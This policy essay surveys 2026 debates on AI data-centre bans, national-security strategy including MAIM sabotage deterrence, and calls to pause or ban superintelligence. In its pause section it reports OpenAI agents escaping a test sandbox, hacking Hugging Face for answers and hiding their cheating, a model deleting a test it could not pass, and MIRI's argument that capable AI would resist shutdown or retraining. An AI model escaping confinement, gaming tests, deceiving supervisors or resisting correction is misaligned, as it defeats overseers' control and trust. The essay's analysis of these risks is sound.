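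Some reports exaggerated what voters had decided about data centres. Mother Jones wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood had either banned data centres or halted all planned ones, but only five of the 41 measures were full bans, and several had no legal force. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) ran under a headline saying that all ten states had voted for bans, but the votes were local.

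#### What voters were deciding

The measures' text mostly concerns physical size and resource use. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the most common approach was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. Bonatesta describes a rule in Grove City, Ohio, that requires voter approval for any development exceeding 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A warehouse or factory could also exceed some of these limits.

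Voters gave similar reasons. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people in several towns were already making hard choices about money and feared higher electricity bills. Others mentioned noise, pollution, water, and officials who had kept projects secret. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes (2026) warns against treating these votes as support for banning superintelligence, which a separate bill in Congress proposes.

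That warning is sound, because a person can use ChatGPT every day and still vote against a data centre near their home. Some voters surely had both AI and data centres in mind. Exit polls found that the two together mattered to many people's choice of candidate, but because the question combined them, the results don't show which one mattered.

The large majorities also probably overstate opposition elsewhere, because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised. A ban in Sunbury, Ohio, passed with 79% of the vote, while a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55% of adults opposed a data centre in their community (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). Support for a temporary stop may be wider. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites another Ohio poll, from Bowling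 Green State University, in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

### The proposed national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing, whatever its use.

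Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release
- prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public
- stop new data centres from raising household bills or harming the environment
- let affected communities approve or reject each project
- rule out subsidies and require union jobs

Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly.

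The AI Data Center Moratorium Act combines two positions. In Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's staff call the plan a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity, and the bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. Federal approval of products partly addresses that fear, but the conditions on utility bills, ownership of wealth and community consent have nothing to do with whether a model is safe. In Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez stressed present harms, including surveillance of Americans by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity prices.

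The combination attracts supporters who would not agree on a single reason. It also makes the moratorium very hard to end, because Congress would first have to settle most of its arguments about AI, including who should receive the profits.

When the bill appeared, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance, in a report published by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects have improved since the election. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, urged Congress to pass it at a press conference on 17 November. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has also called for a data-centre moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

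Still, many Democrats have not endorsed the bill, and President Trump supports rapid construction. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto on their own.

### Objections and replies

#### Refusal moves the harm elsewhere

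A local ban doesn't reduce demand for computing, so a developer may build in the next town instead. WVXU reports that Ohio projects with existing permits will largely go ahead. Existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because new competitors will find it harder to build, according to National Law Review. The Trump administration also wants data centres on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News.

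Supporters of a national moratorium can reply that this is why they want one. Their bill would also ban exports of AI data centre hardware to countries without comparable laws, to try to stop companies from moving abroad. Hardly any country would qualify, so the ban would nearly end American exports of this hardware. The ban would not stop a country that makes its own chips.

Opponents of a project also say that a town has no duty to accept pollution just because another town might get it instead. This argument is reasonable when both towns are free to refuse, but less convincing if well-organised places keep data centres out and poorer ones end up with them, which is the pattern that campaigners in Memphis condemn.

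#### Refusal gives up benefits

The Ohio Chamber of Commerce expects data centres to bring investment, jobs and tax revenue, and its research foundation puts past and planned investment through 2030 at $40 billion. Some officials see a more immediate need. In Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local* (2026), Ted Neitzke, mayor of Port Washington, Wisconsin, says he worries more about having no development, because of what that would mean for the high school and the roads. A city manager in Coweta, Oklahoma, expects local schools to gain most from the data centres planned there.

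These benefits are real for some towns, but the $40 billion does not measure them. Much of it pays for computers made elsewhere, and a town may have given up some tax revenue to attract the project. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres has reached about $1.9 billion.

A town can also try to keep the benefits of a data centre and reduce the harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants large data centres to pay the full extra cost of supplying their power and to be required to disclose their water use, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026). A resident who voted against a data centre because of her bills might accept these terms. If so, she was objecting to the price, whereas someone who opposes the project because of who owns it would still refuse.

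#### Refusal leaves the technology to the less scrupulous

Google's experience with the US military supports this objection. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, a data analysis company that openly seeks military work. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

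The protest did not keep AI out of drone surveillance, but it did keep Google out for several years. Many refusers also hold that people are responsible for what they help to build, even if someone else would have built it. This is a moral claim, so evidence about what the Pentagon did next can't refute it. But employees who leave give up the chance to argue for limits from inside, and those who stay to influence a project may have little say.

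The writers did better than the Google employees because the studios could not easily replace them. Their union covered most of the people who write for American film and television, and production stopped when they stopped working. The Pentagon needed only one other willing company to replace Google. A single teacher or freelance writer is usually in an even weaker position, because a school can assign the class to a colleague and a client can hire someone who uses AI.

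## Why do some put national security first?

People who put national security first worry more about a rival state or an attacker having the most capable AI than about what their own military would do with it, the concern that Google's employees raised.

People who put national security first argue for dominance or protection, and often for both in the same document. Those who argue for dominance want their country to build very capable AI first, because they expect the lead to bring lasting military and economic power. They see rules that slow domestic firms as a danger in themselves. Those who argue for protection worry that capable models will help attackers, whoever builds the models first. They want the state to test models, protect their weights from theft and prepare for emergencies.

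### Dominance

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the full argument for dominance from its supporters' writings:

1. AI systems become able to do most of the research that improves AI. They then build better successors with little or no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.
2. Whoever gets there first pulls away, because a better system also does better research. A small lead keeps growing.
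3. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons, such as drone swarms or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It can then defeat any opponent cheaply, a position known as a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The leader keeps the AI under control throughout.

People who expect AI to cause human extinction accept much of this argument but reject its fourth step. Amadori and colleagues also warn that anyone who controlled such a system could use it to seize power, so a democracy that won the race might still be overthrown from within.

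America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, rests on a milder claim. According to its opening, quoted in Asia Times, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. That could be true even if nobody builds superintelligence. Trump goes further at the front of the plan, calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025).

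The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), held in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, contains the measures meant to achieve this. Under the plan, agencies would repeal rules that hinder AI and limit AI-related funding for states whose own rules might make the money less effective. The government would also speed up environmental permits for data centres and help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries that join "America's AI alliance".

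Trump defended this approach in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", and that he thought winning would help address the risks. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and smart president.

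Trump did not explain what winning would mean or how it would reduce the risks. A lead in AI might give American officials an earlier look at dangerous capabilities and more time to prepare, but it would not stop criminals from using American models.

### Protection

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers support the administration's emphasis on innovation but also argue for protection against the risks of advanced AI. They warn that it could give more people the know-how to make biological weapons, make cyberweapons more autonomous, or malfunction and cause massive damage. Private firms own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States and have much of the expertise, but Egan and colleagues doubt that these firms have the security knowledge or the commercial incentive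 to manage risks to the whole country.

They want the government to build up three capacities:

- **Awareness.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office, would lead on AI risks and get enough money to do so. Congress would protect whistleblowers. Officials would also draft a plan for compulsory testing, in case voluntary cooperation proves inadequate.
- **Agility.** The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a joint working group, prepare plans for particular emergencies and report regularly to Congress.
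- **Incident response.** Agencies and companies would rehearse emergencies together and review each serious incident afterwards. They would also discuss good practice with other countries, including adversaries.

Egan and colleagues defend these measures partly as a way to keep the American lead. They say a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. The comparison is inexact, because American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, largely over cost and weaker demand for electricity.

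Jackson (2026) makes a related argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. He expects damaging accidents to become routine once companies put autonomous AI agents into complicated systems such as supply chains. A country's gain from AI would then be the benefits minus the damage from accidents, added up over years. A country that reaches advanced AI second could therefore overtake the first if it handles accidents better.

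Jackson's scenarios all assume large benefits and vary only the costs. They show that a latecomer could win, but not how likely that is.

### Where the strands conflict

The Action Plan contains both strands. Alongside measures to cut red tape, it has CAISI test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Security agencies would help developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

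Some measures suit both strands. Research into why models behave as they do makes them more useful to an army and less likely to fail dangerously. Other measures force a choice:

| Measure | What dominance favours | What protection favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | As few as possible | Testing, with compulsory rules ready if needed |
| Open-weight models | Wide release, so that the world builds on American models | Caution, because attackers can remove safeguards |
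| Exports | Sales to any country that joins the alliance | Checks on who ends up with the chips and models |
| Data centres | Fast construction | Construction that can withstand attack by another state |

The conflict is plainest for open-weight models. The Action Plan encourages them partly for their "geostrategic value" and leaves the decision to release one to the developer. CAISI would test models in partnership with the same developers. If a test showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the plan provides no power to stop the company from publishing it. Egan and colleagues describe the plan as a high-level blueprint that leaves questions of authority open, and this is one of the most important. In June 2026 the administration moved some way towards protection with an order asking companies to show it certain models before release.

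### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The best-known attempt to combine these strands is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI). Its three parts are deterrence between great powers, measures to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals, and competitiveness.

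The argument for deterrence runs as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals. If that state lost control of it, the rivals would be in danger too.
2. Rivals can't rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they have a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. Frontier models need huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and developers' security is often weak.
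4. Rivals can begin by spying and quietly corrupting a training run. If that fails, they can move on to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. A state that expects this response has much less reason to make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They believed in 2025 that the great powers were already approaching it. To make it more stable, they propose that states tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals check what happens inside them.

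Threats of this kind work poorly against terrorists, who may have no data centres to lose. The second part of the strategy therefore aims to keep dangerous AI out of their reach. Governments would track advanced chips and help protect model weights from theft, while developers would build in safeguards against dangerous requests. In the third part, the United States would make more of its own chips and drones so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off its supply. It would also write laws for autonomous AI agents.

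The first two parts conflict. Developers must protect their weights well enough to stop criminals, yet a rival government must still be able to break in and sabotage the project. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want data centres to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals could then see less and might turn to missiles. The Action Plan recommends the opposite for at least some sites, calling for military and intelligence data centres that can resist the most capable states.

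#### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes MAD, or mutual assured destruction. Under MAD, each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither attacks first.

Under MAIM, unlike MAD, states threaten to strike in response to research, before anyone has attacked. A state that defies the threat may lose some data centres and several months of work, whereas under MAD it could lose its cities.

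In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that AI deterrence differs from mutual assured destruction (MAD) and describe the parallel as a teaching aid. They offer a closer comparison, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which included sabotage by computer virus and, in June 2025, air strikes. The effort delayed the programme but did not produce a stable relationship. It was also one-sided, because Iran had no comparable way to disable American nuclear weapons. This comparison gives less reason for confidence in AI deterrence than the parallel with MAD does.

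### Objections to MAIM

#### Detection

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that reliable observation is harder than the strategy assumes. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, so they might watch an American project closely and still miss its significance.

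Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that spies already watch rivals' technology. Both points are true, but they do not fully answer the objection, because a false alarm under MAIM could lead a government to attack a harmless project. A government following MAIM therefore needs better information than one that is only competing.

#### Unclear thresholds

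Deterrence usually depends on a line that both sides recognise. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford notes that a nuclear attack is such a line and finds no equivalent in AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the proposal does not yet meet the established conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. A country could also add computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war.

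Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at fully autonomous AI research. MIRI's David Abecassis objects that superintelligence might then follow within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months to years. They also argue that vague threats can deter, since nobody has taken down the US power grid even though American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

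The grid example is weak evidence because rivals may have held back for other reasons. Vague threats sometimes work, but a blackout is obvious when it happens, whereas a company that automates a little more of its research every month might reach full automation without any visible event.

#### Escalation

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China. States have mostly carried out such sabotage in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the danger grows if developers learn to resist cyberattacks, because missiles would then be the only threat left.

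Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race itself. They see sabotage as self-defence against a rival's bid for total dominance, which they consider the aggressive act. Agreed steps of escalation would at least give each side a chance to stop before the next one.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend money on defences and would reveal its intentions by doing so. This claim is more modest than the claim that MAIM prevents superintelligence, and it is easier to believe. *Against racing to AGI* likewise concludes that deterrence might slow the most advanced projects for a while but could not stop progress for good.

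#### How likely is it to work?

Delaney puts numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage.
- If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

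Multiplied together, the three estimates come to about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But his second step already includes that delay, so by his figures the chance of it is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. All three estimates are one researcher's judgement. If they are roughly right, there is a 17% chance that serious sabotage occurs and the United States refuses to back down.

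Other writers at RAND look for stability without threats of attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and assurances, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat an all-out race, driven by belief in a lasting first-mover advantage, as itself a serious security risk. Unlike MAIM, which depends on keeping the AI industry vulnerable, their strategy would make the industry tough enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain less by launching one.

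### Does a lead in AI last?

People who seek dominance and people who argue for sabotage both assume that whoever builds superintelligence first will stay ahead. So far, though, AI capabilities have spread quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one expensive gaming graphics card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Benchmarks may overstate small models' abilities, but the trend is clear. The Action Plan expects dangerous capabilities to spread too, calling the risks in American models a likely preview of what adversaries will soon have.

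Armed forces change much more slowly. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916. But in 1940 Germany defeated France and its British allies, largely because it used its tanks better, even though the allies had more. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly received only hundreds. The Action Plan itself names "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large organisations, as the bottleneck for AI. If so, a country may gain more from training its officers and fixing its procurement than from releasing the next model a few months earlier.

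War can speed up the adoption of new technology, as Ukraine's drone forces show. Adoption can also be fast in cyberattacks, because a small team can use a new AI model against foreign computers without waiting for a factory or a new army manual. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal there.

Even a complete monopoly may bring less power than its owner hopes. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, yet the Soviets tightened their hold on Eastern Europe in those years. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon at once. A state can keep its weapons' controls off any network, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack.

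Supporters of the dominance argument can reply that none of these technologies improved itself. If AI took over AI research, the leader might advance faster than rivals could copy it, and might also use AI to speed up its factories and armed forces. The case for dominance then depends on a forecast of recursive self-improvement, which past leads in military technology don't rule out but do little to support. The Action Plan's milder claim, that a large share of the world market brings influence, is much easier to defend. It also gives less reason to treat every safety rule as a threat to the nation.

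### States that lead in neither chips nor models

Governments such as Brazil's and Kenya's depend on foreign chips and mostly on foreign models, so their security worries may be as much about their suppliers as about their enemies. The US government order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 also cut off customers in friendly countries.

The Action Plan offers such states American technology on the condition that they follow American export controls and don't sell China what the United States withholds. If they do sell it, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to some goods made abroad. A country that joins gets better AI but gives up some of its freedom to trade with China.

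MAIM offers these states little. They have no superintelligence project to bargain with, and most could not sabotage anyone else's. They would still suffer if the great powers went to war or lost control of a system. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that even allies would have reason to be gravely concerned if a state let AI take over its AI research. They also suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to falling hopelessly behind.

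Open-weight models look more attractive from this position than they do to the protection strand in Washington, because a government that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever its supplier decides. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with open weights, training data and code. It did not match the best commercial systems, but no foreign government can switch it off. Attackers can also download open models, so a small state that relies on such models needs good cyber defences.

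A few of these states have their own leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the United States needed the Dutch government's help to keep those machines out of China.

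## Why do some want AI development paused or banned?

Supporters of a pause doubt the dominance argument's assumption that whoever built superintelligence could keep it under control. They disagree about how long to stop training the most capable systems and what would have to change before training resumed.

MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the case in a few pages, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both work at MIRI, make it at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has four premises:

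1. AI systems may soon exceed people at nearly all mental tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
3. People could not correct or stop a system that had other goals and was much more capable than they are.
4. The first serious failure could be final, so there may be no second attempt.

MIRI concludes that nobody should build superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it would not destroy humanity. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

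A system has a goal, in the sense used here, if it keeps acting to bring about some outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish has a goal in this sense, which does not imply feelings.

### Will AI soon exceed people?

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to outplaying every human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add hardware far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain. MIRI also expects recursive self-improvement to speed up progress. In early 2025, it would not rule out AI more capable than any person within a year or two.

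Go is a convenient example for MIRI's argument. MIRI also wrote in *The Problem* that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. When MIRI reposted the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader replied that this was false of chess, mathematics and programming, and a defender of the essay admitted that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". Another reader noted that AI's abilities were very uneven, since a model that could solve olympiad mathematics problems still couldn't run a McDonald's.

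The premise could hold even if progress is slow and uneven, because a system that reaches the human level gradually can still pass it. But slow progress could give people time to prepare. One critic estimated that a takeover by AI would be about a third as likely if people had three years with systems roughly as capable as themselves before much stronger ones appeared. Researchers might use those systems to work on safety. A defender of the essay answered that the same systems would speed up work on capabilities at least as much. That seems likely if companies are racing, but less so if governments make them spend the time on safety.

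### Can developers choose a system's goals?

Engineers create a modern AI model by setting up a learning process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI therefore describes AI systems as "grown".

Developers commonly shape a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. MIRI objects that people can't rate a plan too complicated for them to follow, and that a model can learn to behave well under observation without acquiring the goal its developers intended. It compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who crave sugar and invent junk food. MIRI also cites OpenAI, which admitted in July 2023 that it had no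 way to steer a superintelligent AI. Ten months later, the company disbanded the team that was looking for a way to do so.

Everyday experience with chatbots counts against this premise, because they usually do what users ask and companies correct many of their faults. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because developers, unlike natural selection, can examine a model and choose its training material.

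A reader on LessWrong objected that MIRI seems to assume all goals are about equally hard to instil, when some may be easy. Power is useful for almost any purpose, for instance, so developers could probably train a capable system to accumulate it. The reader accepted that they had not yet identified a goal that is both easy to instil and good for people.

MIRI replies that good behaviour proves little, since a system with other goals would also behave well until it had a chance to act on them. It cites a 2024 experiment by Anthropic in which a model hid secret instructions during evaluations. The experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden goal, but because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, it does not show that ordinary training creates one.

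An incident in July 2026 provides better evidence. More than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. Their training had clearly not made them reliably obedient. But they were still pursuing an assignment that people had given them, which is very different from having a lasting goal of their own.

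### Could people still stop it?

Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. MIRI infers that a sufficiently capable system would resist being switched off or retrained, even without any instinct for survival, and that it would win. MIRI asks readers to imagine a system at least as capable as a nation of brilliant scientists who work ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people. Such a system might kill everyone to remove a rival, or as a side effect of using up what people need to live.

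One sceptic on LessWrong, who studies the inner workings of models, replied that switching off a language model is very easy because developers can run it in a sealed software environment and interrupt it whenever they like. This is true of most models now, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. People discovered the attack and investigated it, but they might not manage that with a far more capable system.

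Another reader doubted that a single AI could become so dominant, because markets, bureaucracies and other institutions run the modern world. Hundreds of competing AI designs might restrain one another, much as competition leads bakers to supply bread without being kind. Others replied that many of these systems could be copies of a few models with the same goals. Competition also might not protect people. Peasants lost their land to more profitable uses, often legally, and horses lost their place in the economy to cars. Having many AI systems therefore makes a sudden takeover by one of them less likely, but it gives people little protection if the systems can operate without them.

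This premise also depends heavily on the previous one. If developers could reliably train a system to accept correction, people could fix its other faults. MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to train a system this way.

The physicist Michael Nielsen has a similar fear, but he does not assume that AI escapes control. In Nielsen (2025), *ASI existential risk*, he says the main danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find "rogue" AI implausible. If he is right, learning to control these systems would not by itself make it safe to resume building them.

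### Would there be a second attempt?

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work with superintelligence because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion compared the problem to raising a dragon. Its keepers can safely study it while it is small, but one day it will be strong enough to burn down the city. What they have learned must then work the first time, whether the dragon took a day or ten years to grow up.

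A critic agreed that AI would at some point become able to take over, but denied that safety lessons learned before then would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia without being tested there, because the differences between the two places rarely affect how it works. The difference that most worried the critic was that an AI might be deceiving its testers. If it wasn't, he saw no particular reason why safety methods should stop working just when AI became able to take over.

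The other contributor replied with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and foresee another six, which leaves six surprises. He added that methods already fail, for example when a model deletes a test it can't pass instead of fixing its code, and that companies continue anyway.

Both sides accept that some risk will remain at the first critical attempt, but neither has a good way to measure it. That makes MIRI's 90% figure hard to defend. Someone who was 80% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all four at about 41%. Reaching 90% would require about 97% confidence in each.

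However, people can favour a halt without accepting MIRI's figure. Someone only about 56 to 67% confident in each premise would reach Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, and few governments would license a power station with that chance of killing everyone.

### Six months or for ever

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No major developer paused, and Musk announced a new AI company in July.

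In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did the entrepreneur Richard Branson, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the musician will.i.am, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

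These names show that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but they may not agree on a policy, because the statement did not explain who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support. Requiring public support also goes beyond safety, since the public could reject superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

Other demands are longer or have different conditions for ending:

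| Demand | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of at least six months |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| MIRI | Progress towards superintelligence worldwide | At minimum, scientific consensus that it would not destroy humanity |
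| David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal | Advanced AI development, by international agreement | No fixed date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI temporarily | Repeal for the ban; a working federal regulator for the pause |

MIRI thinks several generations of researchers might be needed to solve the problem, so it would regard six months as almost nothing.

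MIRI first asks governments for an "off switch" rather than an immediate halt. Governments would identify developers, track the necessary hardware and confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also decide in advance who could order a shutdown. A blogger who reviewed the essay on LessWrong strongly supported the off switch but thought a halt would be "both expensive and risky". Officials who agree could still help build the switch, which would also be useful in smaller emergencies.

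### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. The same month, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Private members' bills like his rarely become law without government support.

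#### What counts as superintelligence

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the American bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a broader ban that would have included AGI. It covered systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. In the press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covers only systems that exceed people across most domains.

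Both summaries refer to "human" performance without specifying whether that means an average adult or a leading specialist. A ban based on the average adult might cover models that companies already sell, while one based on a leading specialist might allow a system that was better than almost everyone at almost everything.

The second part of the definition has a different problem, which is that regulators can't test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try. They would need warning signs instead. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions.

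Regulators could test for these abilities, but the list is very broad. It includes deceiving people, which the agents that hid their cheating in July arguably did, so the ban could cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. A system's ability to modify its own functions is closer to the main fear. Casar told reporters that the bill specifically targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

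#### What would stop, and until when

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced AI", which it defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

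This pause is tied to the creation of an office, so it could end without any progress on the problems MIRI describes. The president would appoint the head of the department. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department's posts and approve weak rules, while one who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain in either case, although a later Congress could repeal it.

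People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), this means dissolving the company, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

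Some AI industry staff support Senator Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach".

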